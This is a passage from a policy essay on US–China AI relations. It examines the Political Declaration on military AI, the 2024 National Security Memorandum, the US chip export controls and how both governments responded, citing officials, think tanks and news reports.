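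The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, criticised the Declaration on the day it came out. Michael Klare wrote in its *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) that any state, including the United States, could endorse the principles and "then violate them with impunity". The association wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to keep humans in control of decisions to use lethal force. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots went further and called the Declaration an attempt to undermine work on a treaty.

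Stewart replied to the first of these criticisms in an interview with the association's magazine. She said the Declaration was consistent with work on a treaty and that the United States could accept binding rules "eventually". But she argued that governments did not yet agree on what AI was, and that the technology might outgrow any legal definition. That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because she also said that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can update its lists of chemicals. Austria took part in the working groups while promoting a treaty, which supports her claim that the two efforts are compatible. However, the American Society of International Law's note counts the United States among the states that opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

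The interviewers also asked about reports that Israel was using an AI system called Lavender to choose targets in Gaza and that people were not checking its results carefully. Stewart would not discuss the reports, but said she hoped countries would prevent automation bias. Israel had not endorsed the Declaration, which in any case has no procedure for examining complaints.

The lack of enforcement is a fair criticism, but a treaty was not close either. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons works by consensus, and by 2023 it had not agreed on how to define them. China's absence is the more serious problem for a policy meant to manage competition. Depp writes that talking only to those who already agree "does little to change behavior". Any pressure from the growing coalition had no visible effect on Beijing by September 2024, when China turned down the Seoul blueprint. China made its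 one concession on military AI in direct talks between Biden and Xi.

### The Declaration in 2026

The approach also relied on continued American leadership. The Memorandum of October 2024 directed officials to keep promoting the Declaration, but the Trump administration has been much less interested in such agreements. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that "too many" international efforts favoured "burdensome" regulation (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*).

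At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want limits but fear falling behind their adversaries, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn describe the Declaration's training and support for other countries as work "previously done" and suggest that the REAIM countries take over some of it. Both had championed the Declaration, Horowitz from inside the Pentagon, so they have little reason to exaggerate its decline.

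China's official position at A Coruña partly overlapped with the American Declaration of 2023. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China called for weapons that comply with humanitarian law and "always remain under human control". It also urged countries to give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and to work through the United Nations, where China already has a seat, unlike in the Declaration's working groups.

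## Did the security memorandum and chip controls work against the talks?

The chip controls did not stop China from talking to the United States about AI. But Chinese officials were more interested in discussing the controls than safety, and the administration refused to negotiate over them. The Memorandum probably made less difference, because it mostly covers how American agencies should develop and use AI and contains one instruction about dealing with rivals.

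### The Memorandum's three objectives

The first of three objectives in Biden (2024), *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, was for the United States to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI. Biden ordered officials to protect the AI industry from foreign spies, plan government computing facilities with large-scale AI in mind, and look for ways to speed up visas for skilled foreigners. He also told the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to test at least two of the most advanced models within 180 days, if companies cooperated. The institute would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or carry out malicious acts on their own.

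The second objective was to use powerful AI in defence and intelligence, with safeguards. A companion framework listed the uses agencies had to avoid. For example, a senior official said on a press call the day before the release that agencies could not remove a human from actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House transcript. Washington had therefore set a stricter rule for its own forces than the one it agreed with Beijing in Lima three weeks later.

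The third objective was to shape the international governance of AI with "a wide range of allies and partners". The earlier parts of the Memorandum give agencies dozens of tasks, many with deadlines, but the part on international governance has only one task. The State Department had 120 days to write a strategy for promoting American norms, and the strategy had to include "guidance on engaging with competitors". Biden did not say what the guidance should contain, and he did not mention the AI channel. The deadline was 21 February 2025, a month after he left office.

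The unclassified text refers to "competitors" and "adversaries" but never names China. The officials on the press call did, warning of "strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China". They also said a classified annex dealt mainly with threats from adversaries, so the public text may understate how much of the Memorandum was about China.

### What Sullivan told the officers

Sullivan presented the Memorandum to military and intelligence professionals on 24 October at the National Defense University in Washington. His main worry was that the United States would build the best AI and then adopt it too slowly. He said the country had to deploy AI for national security faster than its rivals, or it could have the best team and "lose because we didn't put it on the field".

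Sullivan justified the safeguards partly on the same grounds. He said that early safety standards had allowed trains to run faster, and that clear rules would make agencies less hesitant to use AI. This was a sensible argument to make to officers who might see the rules as a nuisance, but a Chinese official reading the speech would have seen the American national security adviser recommending AI safety as a way to win a race.

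Sullivan discussed the AI channel in four sentences. He recalled the agreement at Woodside and the meeting in Geneva, and said the United States should always be willing to talk to China about AI to "better understand risks and counter misperceptions". He said the meetings did not lessen American concern about China's use of AI to repress its people, spread misinformation and undermine the security of the United States and its allies.

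He ended by promising the young officers that "we will win the competition for the 21st century". In January, he had told the Council on Foreign Relations that the competition would have no decisive end. The promise was a rallying line and did not change policy, but it shows how differently the administration could describe the same rivalry to different audiences.

### What the controls restricted

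The first major controls, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted China's access to the most powerful computing chips and to the equipment and expertise its factories would need to make their own. American suppliers needed a licence to equip a Chinese plant making logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, and the government would normally refuse one if the plant was Chinese-owned. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses.

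Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by selling China versions with slower connections between chips, which fell just below the limits. The update of 17 October 2023 extended the controls to these chips. Officials now judged chips by their total performance, their performance density and whether they were designed or marketed for data centres, as Chivvis and Hsia explain. The new tests also caught some powerful gaming chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) again cited China's military modernisation. Raimondo gave reporters a broader goal, limiting China's access to chips that "could fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence", according to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023).

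The third round of chip controls came on 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima summit. It covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to AI processors, and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign bodies that American firms may not supply without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists the two aims as "slowing the PRC's development of advanced AI", because of how AI might affect warfare, and impairing China's efforts to build its own chip industry.

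The AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued a week before Biden left office, was mainly about countries other than China. It let close allies buy advanced chips fairly freely, capped sales to most of the world and kept the ban on sales to China. It also controlled the export of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Sullivan had previewed the rule in his October speech as a way to "protect and promote" American technology. A former official described the idea to Chivvis and Hsia as "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers", meant to stop China from getting around the controls through third countries.

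The public explanation for the chip controls changed, though Raimondo said in 2023 that the goal never had. In 2022, officials mostly talked about keeping chips away from the Chinese military. By the end of 2024, they said they wanted to slow China's progress in advanced AI. They still gave military reasons, but hospitals, banks and armies use the same models, so slowing military AI also slows civilian AI.

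### Why officials wanted the largest possible lead

Officials inside the government had the broader aim from the start. Biden officials told Chivvis and Hsia that technology restrictions would be essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence. The NSC's technology staff believed that AI would keep improving rapidly as developers used more computing power, so a small restriction imposed early would have large effects later. They expected the controls to damage relations with Beijing but decided that the benefit outweighed the damage.

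The United States used to try to keep China a couple of generations behind. In September 2022, Sullivan called instead for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Officials reasoned that China could match a cluster of new chips by wiring together enough old ones, especially if it did not mind the cost and the electricity. Their engineering argument may well be right, but the new goal made the policy harder to explain to Beijing. Washington can tell China where the restrictions will stop if it wants a fixed gap, but not if it wants the largest gap it can get, and this makes its promise of a "small yard, high fence" difficult to believe.

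Treasury officials disagreed with the NSC. They thought China would catch up anyway, and that Chinese dependence on American technology would give Washington more leverage in future negotiations about AI. They also argued that cutting China off would push it to build its own chips. The NSC's supporters replied that Xi was already trying to replace American technology, and that continued sales would only help the Chinese military in the meantime. Biden sided with the NSC, but the dispute and heavy lobbying by chipmakers delayed the first controls by months.

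Sullivan defended the restrictions in Lima when a reporter asked about Xi's reference to small yards and high fences, at the same briefing where he announced the nuclear statement. According to the White House transcript, he said that Xi had raised his usual objections, that Biden had "made no bones" about the restrictions, and that they affected "a very small fraction" of trade with China. He also said he would urge the Trump team to keep the policy. His point about the small fraction is a fair answer to the charge that Washington was cutting off trade in general, but it does little to address the complaint about AI, since the few restricted products are the ones that matter most for building it.

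### Did the controls make Beijing less willing to talk?

The official case, as Sullivan put it in January 2024, was that American strength made diplomacy more effective. In his 2026 essay, he goes further and argues that diplomacy is essential because the competition is so intense. This is a good reason to want talks, but it doesn't show that the competition makes them more likely to succeed.

The timing gives the administration some support, since Xi met Biden within weeks of both the 2022 and 2023 controls. When China broke off talks in these years, it was usually over Taiwan. Besides the freeze after Pelosi's visit, it suspended nuclear arms talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to the island. Chivvis and Hsia describe no similar suspension over chips. So Beijing was prepared to keep talking despite the controls, but that doesn't establish Sullivan's claim that American strength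 made it more willing.

The controls had a clearer effect on what China wanted to discuss. Xi pressed Biden to lift them at Woodside, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and Chinese officials raised them again in Geneva. By then, American officials had said they would not negotiate over them.

In the fentanyl agreement at Woodside, the United States made a symbolic concession of a kind it could not offer on AI. Chivvis and Hsia report that China agreed to act against the trade in exchange for the quiet removal of a Chinese police forensic institute from the Entity List. The Americans thought their counterparts needed to show their superiors that China had "received something in return". Intelligence analysts had advised that the listing was purely symbolic, so the United States gave up very little. Sullivan liked to say that Washington did not trade competitive measures for talks, but here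 it made a small concession and got a result. On AI, China wanted access to advanced chips, which the United States could not grant symbolically.

This is the best argument that the controls left little to negotiate, but the administration could reasonably reply that chips were too much to give up. A safety promise from Beijing would be hard to verify, whereas China could use the chips at once. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Biden and Trump were both wrong to treat advanced chips as something to withhold or trade, because smuggling and other routes were already making the restrictions difficult to enforce. If so, the United States was harming its diplomacy with China for the sake of an advantage it was already losing.

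### Two kinds of suspicion

Americans who have dealt with Chinese officials say Beijing often suspected that the safety talks were another way to hold China back. Sullivan, for example, remarked that China tends to see American proposals for limits as a trap. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls and led AI policy towards China at Biden's NSC, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline.

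These accounts come from rivals, but American policy made the suspicion understandable. By the time the delegations met in Geneva, Raimondo had said that Washington wanted to limit the chips behind Chinese AI breakthroughs, and American experts were asking China to worry about the dangers of advanced AI. A Chinese diplomat could reasonably have connected the two. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is similarly critical, describing the chip controls as the defensive half of a plan to help American companies reach AGI first.

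American hawks such as McGuire suspect that Beijing wants safety talks mainly to gain access to American technology. McGuire cites the Chinese complaints in Geneva as proof. He would tighten export controls while keeping them off the agenda. In 2026 he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and that stricter controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. He argues that a wide and growing gap would lead Beijing to want limits on AI for its own protection and make it afraid to break them.

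McGuire's reading of Geneva is plausible, but the meeting proves less than he suggests. A government that sends diplomats to complain about sanctions may be seeking concessions, or it may think sanctions are the most important issue between the two countries. His remedy is also incomplete, because he explains why a frightened China would want limits on American AI but not why a United States with a two-year lead would accept them. And McGuire, a former White House official, recommends safety talks and "maximum pressure" as a single plan, which would reinforce what Chinese officials are said to have suspected all along.

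### Carnegie's verdict

Chivvis and Hsia mostly side with the administration. They conclude that steady diplomacy "dampened the blowback" from the controls and call Beijing's response to the new restrictions of 2023 and 2024 "comparatively subdued". One former White House official said the lesson was to compete intensely while stabilising the relationship "at a higher competitive equilibrium".

China reacted more strongly to the last round of chip controls than to earlier ones. It banned exports to the United States of key minerals used in chipmaking and, a week later, opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia (Axios, *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China*, 2024). Both moves came less than a month after Biden and Xi met in Lima. Chivvis and Hsia think the minerals ban was probably a warning to Trump. They also report that some Biden officials felt freer to act after the election,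 since Beijing was saving its strength for a trade war with Trump. One official compared the mood to "a child pushing buttons in the elevator". China's earlier reactions may have been milder because of diplomacy, its weak economy, or both.

Chivvis and Hsia are less positive about cooperation and find limited progress on climate, global health and AI norms. They conclude that China's own reticence and a lack of bipartisan support in Washington probably mattered more than the sharper parts of the competition. China's long resistance to military crisis channels, which began well before the chip controls, supports this view. But on AI, China's reticence is hard to separate from the effects of competition, because the controls gave China a new reason to be reticent. Beijing would probably have been a reluctant partner on AI safety even without the controls, and they probably made it more reluctant.

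### What happened to the policies

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had called for the Memorandum. Three days later, he ordered a review of everything officials had done under the order. The Memorandum was a separate document and did not lapse automatically, but with Biden out of office, Trump's State Department would decide whether to write the strategy on competitors. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

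The diffusion rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

The chip controls lasted longer, but Trump was more willing to bargain over them. Sullivan still defended them that September, telling The Wire China in *Walling Off China* (2025) that frontier AI would bring advantages "that America should never surrender to China". In December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip far more powerful than those it could previously sell to China, to approved Chinese customers. In return, he asked for a quarter of the revenue.
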